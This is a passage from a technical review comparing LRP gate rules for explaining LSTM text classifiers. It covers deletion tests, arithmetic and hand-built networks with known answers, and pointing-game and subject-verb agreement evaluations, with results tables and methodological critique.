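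Arras and colleagues repeated the test on the bi-directional LSTM in their Copenhagen paper. They kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each by setting their embeddings to zero. They calculated the relevances once for each full sentence, with the true class as the target. If the network's accuracy on these sentences matched its overall 46.3%, it classified about 856 correctly and 993 incorrectly.

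Accuracy starts at 100% for the correctly classified sentences, so it can only fall, and at 0% for the misclassified ones, so it can only rise. A steep curve means the ranking found influential words. Arras and colleagues compared LRP-all with the squared gradient and with random deletion averaged over ten runs.

LRP-all gave the steepest curve in both directions. On the misclassified sentences, deleting words by squared gradient did worse than deleting them at random. The squared gradient is lowest for words such as "of" and "that", which barely affect the network, whereas random deletion sometimes removes a word that contributed to the error. Arras and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their newsgroup study, where deleting the words with the lowest squared gradients changed accuracy less than random deletion did.

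The Copenhagen test is good evidence that LRP-all finds these words better than the squared gradient does. It included no other gate rule, so it could not show whether LRP-all was the best choice.

### Ten rankings of the same sentences

In their 2019 workshop paper, Arras and colleagues ran the comparison with all four gate rules and several other methods. They used the same 1,849 sentences and two directions but removed only one, two or three words, this time by cutting them out and joining up the rest of the sentence.

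They reported the results on a relative scale. If $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy that a ranking produces, its score is in effect

$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Removing words at random scores 0, and removing them in the order given by Occlusion on the class probability scores 100. Suppose random removal lowered accuracy by 10 points and Occlusion lowered it by 50. A method with a score of 97 would then have lowered it by 48.8 points, and one with a score of 15 by 16 points. A negative score means the method did worse than random removal.

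| Ranking method | Most relevant words first, correctly classified sentences | Least relevant words first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in raw score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
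| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

LRP-all did far better than the other LRP rules. With one forward and one backward pass, it found words about as influential as those Occlusion found by running the network once for every word. LRP-half and LRP-abs did no better than chance in either direction, and LRP-prop did slightly better.

The table can't rank LRP-all, contextual decomposition and the two versions of Occlusion, because the gaps between them are too small. Arras and colleagues give a standard deviation of up to 16 points for the first column, presumably across the removal of one, two and three words. That is larger than the difference between 92 and 100. The table does separate all four methods from the other three gate rules.

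The book chapter by Arras and colleagues extends the test to five words per sentence and reports curves instead of a single score. For the correctly classified sentences, Occlusion, LRP-all and contextual decomposition again performed about equally well, followed by Gradient × Input and then the squared gradient. For the misclassified sentences, Occlusion on the probability performed best, followed by Occlusion on the raw score, LRP-all, contextual decomposition and Gradient × Input. The chapter describes LRP-prop, LRP-abs and LRP-half as "almost equivalent to random" in both directions.

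In the 2019 comparison, LRP did better than the gradient-based methods only with the LRP-all rule. With any of the other three gate rules, it did worse than Gradient × Input in both directions, and on the correctly classified sentences it also did worse than the squared gradient. Later work has sometimes cited this evidence too broadly. For example, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) cites it for the claim that LRP works better than gradient-based methods on text classification.

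### Why LRP-all scores only half as much on the misclassified sentences

LRP-all falls from 97 to 49 when the test switches to misclassified sentences, and Occlusion on the raw score falls from 96 to 50. The drops are nearly identical, which suggests that the gate rule doesn't cause them. Both methods explain only the raw score of the true class, not the other four scores.

A wrong prediction is corrected when the true class's score exceeds that of the class the network predicted. Deleting a word can do this by raising the true class's score or lowering the predicted class's score. Occlusion on the probability reflects both effects because the softmax function computes each probability from all five scores. Arras and colleagues give the same reason for the gap between the two versions of Occlusion.

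LRP could account for the rival class if it started from the difference between the two classes' scores. That difference is also a weighted sum of the final hidden states, so this wouldn't require a new rule. The 2019 comparison didn't include this variant.

### Why three gate rules did no better than chance

LRP-half and LRP-abs put the three words in "dull but charming" in nearly the right order, but on real reviews they did about as well as ranking words at random. Two differences between the example and the trained model may explain this.

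The reviews are longer than the example, so LRP-half leaves about one part in two million of the last hidden state's relevance on the direct route back to the first of 20 words. The rest goes to the gates. In the example, the gates' share went to the current word, but in the trained model a sum rule divides it among each gate's many inputs. When the weighted sum of those inputs is close to zero, words that hardly matter can get huge relevances of either sign. LRP-all avoids this problem because it sends no relevance to the gates.

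If this is right, a larger epsilon might help LRP-half and LRP-abs, since it absorbs relevance at those sums. Arras and colleagues ran both with an epsilon of 0.001 and don't report trying a higher value for either. They used 0.2 for LRP-prop. The chapter states its epsilon for weighted sums and gate products together, so the larger value probably applied to both. If so, LRP-prop differed from the other rules in how it treated weighted sums as well as gates, and its scores of 15 and 11 reflect both changes. The larger epsilon may even be the reason it did better than LRP-half and LRP-abs.

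Arras and colleagues chose the epsilon of 0.2 for numerical stability and did not tune any of the rules for the deletion test. A fairer comparison would choose the best epsilon for each rule on the 1,101 sentences that the dataset reserves for tuning. Tuning seems unlikely to close a gap of more than 80 points, particularly as the same three rules also fail on arithmetic problems with known answers, but it could change their order.

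### One network and one choice of class

All three LSTM tests used the same trained network. The ten runs of random deletion show how much the baseline varies by chance, but not how much the results would vary if the LSTM were retrained from different starting weights. Arras and colleagues could measure this kind of variation in their arithmetic task, where they trained 50 networks, but they didn't do the same for sentiment.

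The network classified only 46.3% of sentences correctly across five classes, so many of its predictions probably had such narrow margins that deleting almost any word could change them. The relative scale removes this effect from the comparison, but it also means a reader of the table can't tell whether random removal changed 5% of the predictions or 30%.

Using the true class as the target instead of the predicted class makes a difference only for misclassified sentences, since the two classes are otherwise the same. Someone who wants an explanation for a new review has no label and has to explain the predicted class, as Arras and colleagues recommend. More than half of this network's five-class predictions are wrong, yet none of the three tests checks the explanation a user would see for a wrong prediction. A test that covers these explanations would delete words from every sentence in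 order of their relevance for the predicted class and count how often that prediction changes.

### Why Occlusion has an advantage

Occlusion ranks words by how much the prediction changes when each one is removed, which is almost the same as the test. When a single word is removed, Occlusion on the probability is close to the best possible ranking by construction, so its score of 100 is a practical ceiling. Arras and colleagues describe the method as a brute-force search for the words to which the network is most sensitive. LRP-all and contextual decomposition scored close to 100 without this built-in advantage.

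*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a bi-directional LSTM trained on IMDB film reviews. The experiment removes words one after another and tracks the model's score, and lower results are better. Sobol, which ranks words by masking about half of the text at random many times, reached 0.461, while the best method with access to the network's internals reached 0.529. Sobol can account for words that act together, which Occlusion misses, but it also gets its ranking by removing words.

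*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists a common criticism of deletion tests, which is that deletion is itself a way of ranking words, so a good score may show only that an explanation method resembles deletion. The 2019 scale explicitly compares methods with Occlusion, whose score is 100 by definition. LRP-all's score of 97 therefore shows that its top words have about as much effect when deleted as Occlusion's. Showing that the network also relied on those words requires tests that don't involve deletion.

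Edin and colleagues also propose a better upper limit. For short texts, they try every order of deletion. For longer texts, they use beam search, which extends only the few best orders at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for the binary version of the sentiment treebank. A 20-word review would take about 5 × 20², or 2,000, runs of the network, which is practical for an LSTM with 60 hidden units per direction.

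Their main finding is that deletion scores can't be compared between models. Suppose two linear models each take four inputs, all equal to 1, and the first has weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 while the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The weights explain each model perfectly. But if we delete the inputs from largest weight to smallest, the drop in output, averaged over the four deletions, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second model's weights are concentrated on fewer inputs.

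Within one model, the ranking of explanation methods was much more stable. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings on the longer treebank sentences before and after correcting for each model's limits. Kendall's tau was 0.90 when they deleted the highest-ranked words first and 0.92 when they deleted the lowest-ranked first. The order of the methods in the LSTM table should therefore be more reliable than the numbers.

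### Does a review with missing words still tell us anything?

Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data. Without its two adjectives, "A worthy entry into a very difficult genre" becomes "A entry into a very genre". If the prediction changes, we can't be sure whether the cause is the loss of the adjectives' meaning or the ungrammatical sentence that remains.

Poerner and colleagues objected that cutting words out can leave partly ungrammatical sentences. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this, but they prefer cutting words to setting their embeddings to zero because it leaves more natural text. They report that the two methods gave similar results. Edin and colleagues don't think nonsensical text is a problem in itself, because the aim is to describe the network, not a human reader.

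Cutting and zeroing agree on average accuracy, but they can disagree about a single word, as they did about "but" in "dull but charming". *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of image models, handles the same uncertainty by choosing its main method of replacing pixels before testing, then repeating the test with another method.

For transformers, the method of removing words clearly affects how far accuracy falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed random words from the input of two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered input was less familiar to the model. On the binary sentiment treebank, zeroing embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing words with its mask token, a placeholder that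 the model saw during pretraining. Deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from its attention mechanism. The sentiment model is an LSTM, which has no mask token or attention mechanism, so it can't use either of these gentler methods.

Hase and colleagues disagree with the usual form of the objection. They argue that once a network is trained, removing the words is clearly what changed its prediction. On that view, the LSTM test soundly identifies which words change the prediction when they are removed. They worry instead that the network never learned how to respond to inputs with words removed, so its response depends partly on its random starting weights and other accidents of training. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

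One study tested a remedy: training models on extra copies of each text with most of the words missing. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. Deletion scores then changed a great deal. For explanations found by random search, the score for removing important words fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points. But large differences between methods remained. In the study's main results on five datasets, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the text, beat two other standard methods on this measure with both kinds of training. Those two methods switched order on one dataset when the training changed. By analogy, the gap between LRP-all and LRP-half would probably remain after a similar change in training, but the gap between LRP-all and contextual decomposition might not.

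Li and colleagues trained the sentiment LSTM on phrases as well as full sentences, so short and incomplete text is closer to its training data than to that of a network trained only on whole reviews. But a review with words deleted from the middle is not a grammatical phrase, and deleting three words removes 30% of a ten-word sentence.

### Recent criticism of deletion tests

Work on other kinds of model gives further reasons for caution. *AttributionLab* (2023) used networks designed so that the important inputs were known in advance. When deletion produced images unlike the training data, the deletion test's ranking of explanation methods agreed much less with the true ranking. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing deletion tests on image classifiers often failed to tell real explanations from random ones. On the LSTM, by contrast,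 five of the methods scored far above random removal. The near-zero scores of the three weak gate rules could in principle come from an insensitive test, but the success of LRP-all on the same sentences makes this unlikely.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that text with erased or masked words was often out of distribution for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma model, meaning it was unlike the text the model was trained on. The text stayed in distribution when a second model rewrote the important words instead. In a film review, this would mean replacing "charming" with another plausible word. The change in the prediction then depends on the replacement as well as on the word removed.

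*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several other repairs. ROAR retrains the model on inputs without the important features, to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining, after its developers found that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. Retraining would be a poor fit for comparing LRP rules, because the retrained LSTM would have different gates from the one whose predictions we want to explain.

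Nobody knows the true importance of a word in an ordinary sentence from the sentiment treebank, so a low score could mean a bad explanation or a bad test. To check the test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) selects sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and pairs each with a copy that lacks only that word. Deleting a positive word should lower the model's preference for "positive". The sentences are limited to one sentiment word because a second would still convey the sentiment after the first was deleted.

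This redundancy affects the LSTM test too. Deleting "funny" from a review that also contains "charming" may leave the prediction unchanged, even if the network used both words. Removing several words per sentence and comparing different methods on the same sentences both reduce the problem, but neither eliminates it.

"Faithfulness" also has several meanings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the response to deletion from whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output, and notes that methods built to add up pass the second test trivially. The two measures need not agree for LRP rules. LRP-all and LRP-half both conserve relevance, apart from what epsilon and the biases absorb, but their deletion scores are 97 and −3.

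### Deletion with fixed or changing gates

If the gates and the $\tanh$ ratios stayed fixed, zeroing a word's embedding would lower the score by the word's LRP-all relevance, apart from the effect of epsilon. But the network recalculates its gates each time a word is removed. Deleting "but", for example, changes the forget gate at that position and may change the gates at every later one. LRP-all could therefore have failed the test, and its score of 97 is evidence that changes in the gates seldom altered which words mattered most in these reviews.

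*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses a similar distinction to evaluate explanations of large language models. One version of its test recalculates the model's attention after the input changes, while the other keeps the original attention weights so that the result mainly reflects the content of the altered words. Applying both versions to the LSTM would show how much of a word's influence passes through the gates, but none of the work discussed here reports such a test.

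Huang and Chan are mainly concerned with a different flaw, which affects some recent tests that hide each word at random with a probability that depends on its attribution. In these tests, a method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling the attributions until every method keeps the same expected number of words. The LSTM tests avoid the problem because they remove the same number of words from a given sentence whichever method is being tested.

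### Relevance in use: debugging a classifier

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) uses LRP to help people repair text classifiers. It calculates which words activate each feature (each number in the vector that the last layer uses for its decision) and displays them as a word cloud. People judge whether the cloud fits the class that the feature supports, and the researchers switch off the features that don't fit.

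Most of the experiments used convolutional networks, but an appendix applies the method to bi-directional LSTMs with 30 features, using code adapted from the Copenhagen paper. Each feature had two word clouds, one showing the three words with the highest positive relevance in each training text and the other the three with the most negative relevance. Crowd workers scored the clouds, and the researchers sorted the features into three ranks of ten, from A (best) to C. If the clouds described the features correctly, switching off the rank A features should hurt the model most.

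The table gives the macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, after the researchers switched off each group and retrained the last layer. The Yelp task was to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the Amazon task was to sort product reviews into four categories.

| Features switched off | Convolutional network, Yelp | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
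| None | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Rank A | 0.676 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Rank B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Rank C | 0.743 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| Ranks A and B | 0.599 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| Ranks B and C | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

As expected, the convolutional network performed worst without rank A and slightly better without rank C. For the LSTM on Yelp, removing rank A barely lowered its score, while removing rank B lowered it by 0.014. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call this result unexpected and suggest that their word clouds might not explain LSTM features accurately. On the Amazon task, the LSTM's ranks followed the expected order, though A and B were only 0.005 apart.

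This is weak evidence against LRP-all. The differences on Yelp are small, and each figure is the average of only three trained networks. The retrained last layer could make up for the missing features, and the LSTM evidently had redundant features, since it lost less than 0.04 on Yelp without ranks A and B. A list of the top three words per text discards their order and context, which an LSTM can use. The workers may also have misjudged some of the clouds. The study tested only one relevance rule and can't separate these causes from a fault in that rule.

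The study shows that a good deletion score for single sentences doesn't guarantee a good summary of a whole feature. The researchers started LRP from a hidden feature instead of a class score and pooled the results over a training set, and the deletion tests on the sentiment model cover neither step.

### Relevance in use: summarising news

Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, applied LRP to a much harder task, summarizing news articles. Their network reads up to 400 words of an article with a bi-directional LSTM and writes the summary with another LSTM, which uses attention to focus on parts of the article. They used LRP-all in the LSTMs and also treated the attention weights as gates that receive no relevance. At the weighted sums, they shared the bias equally among the inputs, a variant that had done slightly worse than the default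 in the Copenhagen test.

The researchers produced a relevance map of the article for each of the first 50 words of the summary. The 50 maps were almost identical, even for unrelated words, although the attention weights changed greatly from one word to the next. Leaving out the relevance that passed through the attention mechanism barely changed the maps. The researchers suspect that most of the information passed through the LSTM's state and that the network made little use of attention. For one article about a plane crash, the summary mentioned a video, but the map did not highlight the word "video" in the article.

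To check the maps, they averaged the absolute relevance of each word over all 50 and deleted words in order of that average. In one article, removing the top 7% of words reduced the summary to a string of placeholders for unknown words, while removing the bottom 7% left it largely intact. In another, the two deletions damaged the summary about equally. The maps for the two articles looked equally plausible, so a reader could not have told from their appearance which one to trust.

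Tuckey and colleagues judged the damage by reading the summaries and give no overall figure, so we don't know how often the maps failed. Their network also wrote poor, often repetitive summaries, which makes it harder to tell when they got worse. Averaging absolute values over 50 words may also have blurred differences between the maps, although the maps differed little anyway. We therefore can't assume that the deletion scores from film reviews apply to a network that writes text, even with the same gate rule. Tuckey and colleagues recommend checking the maps by deletion before relying on them, and argue that this step is at least as important as producing them.

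## Which rule passes tests with a known answer?

When a deletion test gives an odd result, the cause may be the explanation, the network or the damaged sentence. We could tell which if we knew how much each word of a review contributed to the network's output, but nobody does. Human judgment is a poor substitute, because a network may rely on clues that people ignore. In an example from Poerner and colleagues, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network trained on the collection probably learns to associate the name with that topic. LRP marked "Kolstad" as relevant in one electronics post and the human annotator did not, but LRP may well have been right.

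Researchers have built tasks where the correct explanation follows from how they made the data or the network. In most of these, they tested LRP with only one gate rule. The exception is an arithmetic task, on which they compared all four.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In their 2019 workshop paper, Arras and colleagues trained tiny LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each step is a pair of values, one of which is zero. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the numbers $n_a$ and $n_b$ come first in their pairs, as in (0.8, 0). At all other steps, the nonzero number comes second, as in (0, 0.7), and the network has to ignore it. The correct output is $n_a + n_b$ in one version and $n_a - n_b$ in the other.

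Since the output is a simple sum, the correct relevance is $n_a$ for step $a$, $n_b$ or $-n_b$ for step $b$, and zero for all other steps. Older versions of this task flag the two numbers with separate markers, but Arras and colleagues left these out because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get.

Each network has one memory cell and 17 parameters: four for each of the three gates, four for the cell input and one output weight. It was trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested on 2,500 longer sequences of 13 or 14 steps. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached the required mean squared error of below 0.0001. The researchers kept 50 successful networks per task and applied each explanation method to every test sequence.

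None of the LRP rules used a stabiliser, so the four LRP variants differ only in how they treat the gates. This comparison is therefore cleaner than the deletion test, where LRP-prop had a larger epsilon than the others. The table shows how closely the relevance of steps $a$ and $b$ correlated with the two numbers, and what share of all absolute relevance fell on those two steps. All values are percentages, averaged over the 50 networks.

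| Method | Addition: $n_a$ | Addition: $n_b$ | Addition: share | Subtraction: $n_a$ | Subtraction: $n_b$ | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP-half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
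| Gradient × Input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

LRP-all is the only one of the four gate rules that passes, and it passes both versions of the test. On subtraction, LRP-prop and LRP-abs put no more relevance on the two correct steps than an even spread would, which is about 15% in a sequence of 13 or 14 steps. LRP-half put 42% there, but the amounts had little relation to the numbers at those steps.

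A correlation can be perfect even if every relevance is ten times too large, so the researchers also checked whether the relevances of the two steps added up to the network's output. For LRP-all, the mean squared error of this sum was 0.000002 for addition and 0.0008 for subtraction. For the other three rules, it was between 1.1 and 1.3 for addition and between 0.04 and 0.05 for subtraction. These three rules did roughly as badly as assigning zero relevance to both steps, which would give errors of about 1.17 for addition and 0.04 for subtraction.

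The gates probably cause the failures. To block an irrelevant number, a gate has to take it as input, so any relevance that these three rules send to the gates can flow to the irrelevant numbers or end up in the gates' biases.

### Why subtraction is harder

A network can add numbers without using their order. In the subtraction task, every number is positive and only their order determines which one is subtracted, so the network has to track which came first.

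A single memory cell could compute the difference $n_a - n_b$. Suppose its forget and output gates are always 1, and its input gate is 1 when a number is in first place and 0 otherwise. Its cell input is $-x - 2h$, where $x$ is the number in first place and $h$ is the previous hidden state. We ignore the $\tanh$ functions to keep the arithmetic simple. If $n_a = 0.8$ and $n_b = 0.6$, step $a$ writes −0.8. At step $b$ the cell input is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0, so the final state is −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2, the correct difference.

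LRP-all with the plain rule gives the right answer. It divides the 0.2 into −0.8 for the old state and 1.0 for the new content. The new content splits into −0.6 for $n_b$ and 1.6 for the previous hidden state. The old state and the previous hidden state both lead back to step $a$, so step $a$ gets −0.8 + 1.6 = 0.8, and step $b$ gets −0.6.

Occlusion gets only one of the two numbers right. If we blank out $n_a$, the cell treats $n_b$ as the first number and outputs −0.6. The output falls by 0.8, which is the correct relevance for $n_a$. If we blank out $n_b$, the cell still holds −0.8, so the output falls by 1.0, which gives $n_b$ a relevance of 1.0 instead of −0.6. The trained networks may work differently, but they show the same pattern: Occlusion tracked the first number almost perfectly and the second one poorly.

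Arras and colleagues suggest that the networks become unreliable because every training input contained two relevant numbers. This could also explain why three quarters of Occlusion's relevance fell on irrelevant steps. A blanked step contains the pair (0, 0), which never occurs in training, and a gate that learned to close for numbers of 0.5 or more may stay partly open for a zero.

They suspect that the linear approximation in contextual decomposition becomes inaccurate when the gates saturate (are almost fully open or closed). The method's results also varied widely between networks. Its correlation with $n_a$ had a standard deviation of 39 points, against 3.5 for LRP-all.

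The arithmetic and deletion tests give conflicting results for most of the methods outside LRP. Occlusion and contextual decomposition scored near the top in deletion but failed at subtraction, while Gradient × Input passed both arithmetic tasks but scored only 66 in deletion. LRP-all is the only method that did well in both.

### How much a pass proves

Arras and colleagues call the arithmetic task a necessary but not sufficient test. The task has a linear answer and uses a network with one cell, whereas the sentiment model has 120 cells and its answer is far from linear. In their book chapter, they add that LRP-all does worse on the same arithmetic when the LSTM has more memory cells.

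They also argue that a method that fails on the smallest possible LSTM is generally less suited to larger ones. This is a reasonable presumption, but the known answer in this test comes from the task, not the network. The networks agree with the subtraction formula on sequences like those they trained on, but may not follow it elsewhere. When Occlusion assigns $n_b$ the wrong relevance, it still correctly measures how the network responds to a missing number, whereas the test checks whether the relevance matches the arithmetic.

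### Networks with weights set by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so how they work is known. All four solve their tasks perfectly. Hao explained their outputs using LRP-all with an epsilon of 0.001, as well as four other methods.

The simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its single cell goes up by about 0.46 for each a and down by the same amount for each b, so every letter should get relevance of the same size, positive for a and negative for b. But in the string "aabbb", only the last b got relevance. After "aabb" the cell is back at zero, so its old state contributes nothing to the final sum and the first four letters get no relevance.

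Hao tested this explanation by opening the gates slightly less than fully, so that the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced opening like "aabb". LRP left the balanced part blank in 0.2% of the strings when the counter missed zero by about 0.009 on average, but in 99.8% when it missed by only 0.000003.

The problem here is probably the calculation, not the gate rule. In a frozen copy of this network, each a adds 0.46 to the cell and each b subtracts 0.46, so Gradient × Input on that copy gives exactly the expected relevances, up to a common factor. The step-by-step version of LRP-all loses them because it multiplies a relevance of zero by each letter's share, which epsilon keeps finite, so the result is zero. Differentiating the frozen copy avoids dividing by the counter.

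LRP did better than gradient-based methods on another network, an LSTM that reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. LRP highlighted the matching opening bracket whenever there was one. The gradient-based methods gave every bracket zero relevance because the relevant cell input was so saturated that its slope was zero. LRP avoids this because the ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ stays above zero.

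The remaining two networks both check whether a string contains one of four pairs, such as an a followed at any distance by a b, but they do it in different ways. One counts pairs. For the string "acb", LRP gave relevance to the b but not to the a, because the a only allows the later b to increase the pair counter. The other network tracks its progress as a sequence of states, and there LRP gave relevance only to the last letter.

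To measure these failures, Hao repeatedly deleted the most relevant letter until no pair was left. Shorter strings of the same letters are still valid inputs, so this test does not create ungrammatical text.

| Ranking method | Share deleted, pair-counting network | Share deleted, state-tracking network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 43% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| Occlusion | 62% | 53% |
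| LRP-all | 64% | 96% |
| Gradient × Input | 66% | 96% |
| Random | 96% | 96% |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many inputs between a blank one and the real one. It came close to the best possible result on one network and did no better than chance on the other, although both networks give the same answer for every string. How well an explanation method works therefore depends on the mechanism inside the network, which we don't know for a trained sentiment model. Hao tested no LRP gate rule other than LRP-all, so these results don't show whether another rule would avoid its weaknesses.

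### Finding the right sentence in a mixed review

Poerner and colleagues tested explanations on real text, arranged so that they knew roughly where the evidence should be. They trained networks to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative and to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Then they cut the test texts into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents.

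If the network classifies a hybrid review as positive, the method scores a hit when the word it ranks as most relevant to "positive" comes from a sentence that was originally part of a positive review. Image researchers call this kind of test a pointing game. Poerner and colleagues discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the sentences. This removed almost no reviews but 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids, leaving about 7,550 reviews and just over 3,000 newsgroup hybrids.

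The networks included a bi-directional LSTM and a bi-directional GRU, each with 75 hidden units per direction. They classified about 96.5% of ordinary Yelp reviews correctly, so they are much less likely to make odd decisions than the sentiment treebank model.

For LRP they used the epsilon rule with an epsilon of 0.001 and treated the gates as weights, which amounts to LRP-all. They also tested DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that explains the difference between the text's score and the score for a blank input, again treating the gates as weights. Their own method, LIMSSE, runs the network on thousands of short random extracts from the text and fits a linear model to the results.

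### Finding the subject of a verb

A few strong words are usually enough to classify a review, so hybrid documents don't test whether a method can follow word order. Poerner and colleagues therefore added a grammar task. A left-to-right network reads an English sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the answer depends on the subject, "link", not on the nearer noun "editor". A method scores a hit if it assigns the most relevance to the subject.

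The test used about 1.4 million Wikipedia sentences where the network predicted the right form, which it did 99% of the time. The table gives the percentage of hits in each test.

| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Subject, GRU | Subject, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all with epsilon | 92 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT, gates as weights | 91 | 94 | 82 | 78 | 91 | 85 |
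| LIMSSE | 94 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
| Cell decomposition | 79 | 92 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| Gradient × Input | 88 | 81 | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Occlusion | 80 | 74 | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

LIMSSE did best on the hybrid documents but poorly on the grammar task. Its extracts are at most six words long, so it can't detect a link between a verb and a more distant subject. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have scored 66%, about the same as LIMSSE. Occlusion did the reverse, matching LRP on grammar but barely beating a randomly chosen word on the Yelp LSTM. Only LRP and DeepLIFT did well throughout.

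Random words score about 70% on Yelp because most sentences in a hybrid review usually come from reviews of the predicted class. This makes it hard to tell good methods from mediocre ones, so the newsgroup results are more informative.

Hits also depend on assumptions that sometimes fail. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and a network can predict whether a verb is singular or plural without using its subject. In "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a sensible clue that the verb is plural, but the test counts it as a miss. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between methods more than the absolute percentages.

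They also looked at about 20,000 sentences where the network chose the wrong verb form. In these sentences, the most relevant word should at least be a noun with the predicted number, such as a singular noun that misled the network into choosing "is". LRP's most relevant word met this condition in 58% of the sentences for the GRU and 52% for the LSTM, compared with 12% for a random word. Of the tests with known answers, this one comes closest to checking whether a rule can explain a wrong decision for the predicted class, which the deletion tests on the sentiment model left out.

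These experiments show that LRP-all with epsilon works well on trained recurrent networks, including GRUs and tasks that depend on distant words. Poerner and colleagues didn't test LRP-half, LRP-abs or LRP-prop, so the results can't show that LRP-all beats them. The comparison with Gradient × Input gives some indirect evidence about gates. On convolutional networks with rectifiers, where the two methods should agree, both scored 86% on Yelp and 89% on newsgroups. On the LSTMs, LRP was ahead by 10 to 20 points. That lead must come from holding the gates fixed, from using the $\tanh$ ratio instead of the slope, or from both, but the experiments don't separate these effects.

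### When LRP judges the network instead

Poerner and colleagues assumed that the network relied on the subject in the verb task, and judged explanations by whether they found it. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* later used the same task but assumed that LRP was reliable, using it to test whether a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text relied on the subject. The paper uses only LRP-all, so it can't help us choose a gate rule, but it shows how uncertain a "known" answer can be.

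The study applies LRP to the difference between the scores for two verb forms, such as "are" and "is", instead of to one score. This variant could have accounted for the rival class in the deletion tests on the sentiment model. The test sentences follow ten fixed templates. LRP ranked the subject highest in 65% of the simplest sentences, such as "The senators laugh", but in only 16% of sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh". Across the templates, these percentages correlated with the network's accuracy at choosing the verb form (0.65), which is some evidence that both reflect whether the network had found the subject.

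Two findings are harder to interpret:

- **Two verbs with one subject.** For "The farmers smile and swim", the network chose the right form 99% of the time, yet the subject ranked highest in only 25% of the sentences. Much of the relevance fell on "smile" and "and". The study concludes that the network took the number from the first verb, which is a sound strategy. A pointing game would have counted these explanations as failures.
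- **The word "the".** It often received as much relevance as the nouns, although it is the same in the singular and the plural. The study suggests that "the" adjusts the weight of the noun that follows it. That may be true, but the epsilon rule can also produce large opposing relevances for neighbouring words, and with only one rule we can't rule this out.

### The dispute over LRP's poor results on LSTMs

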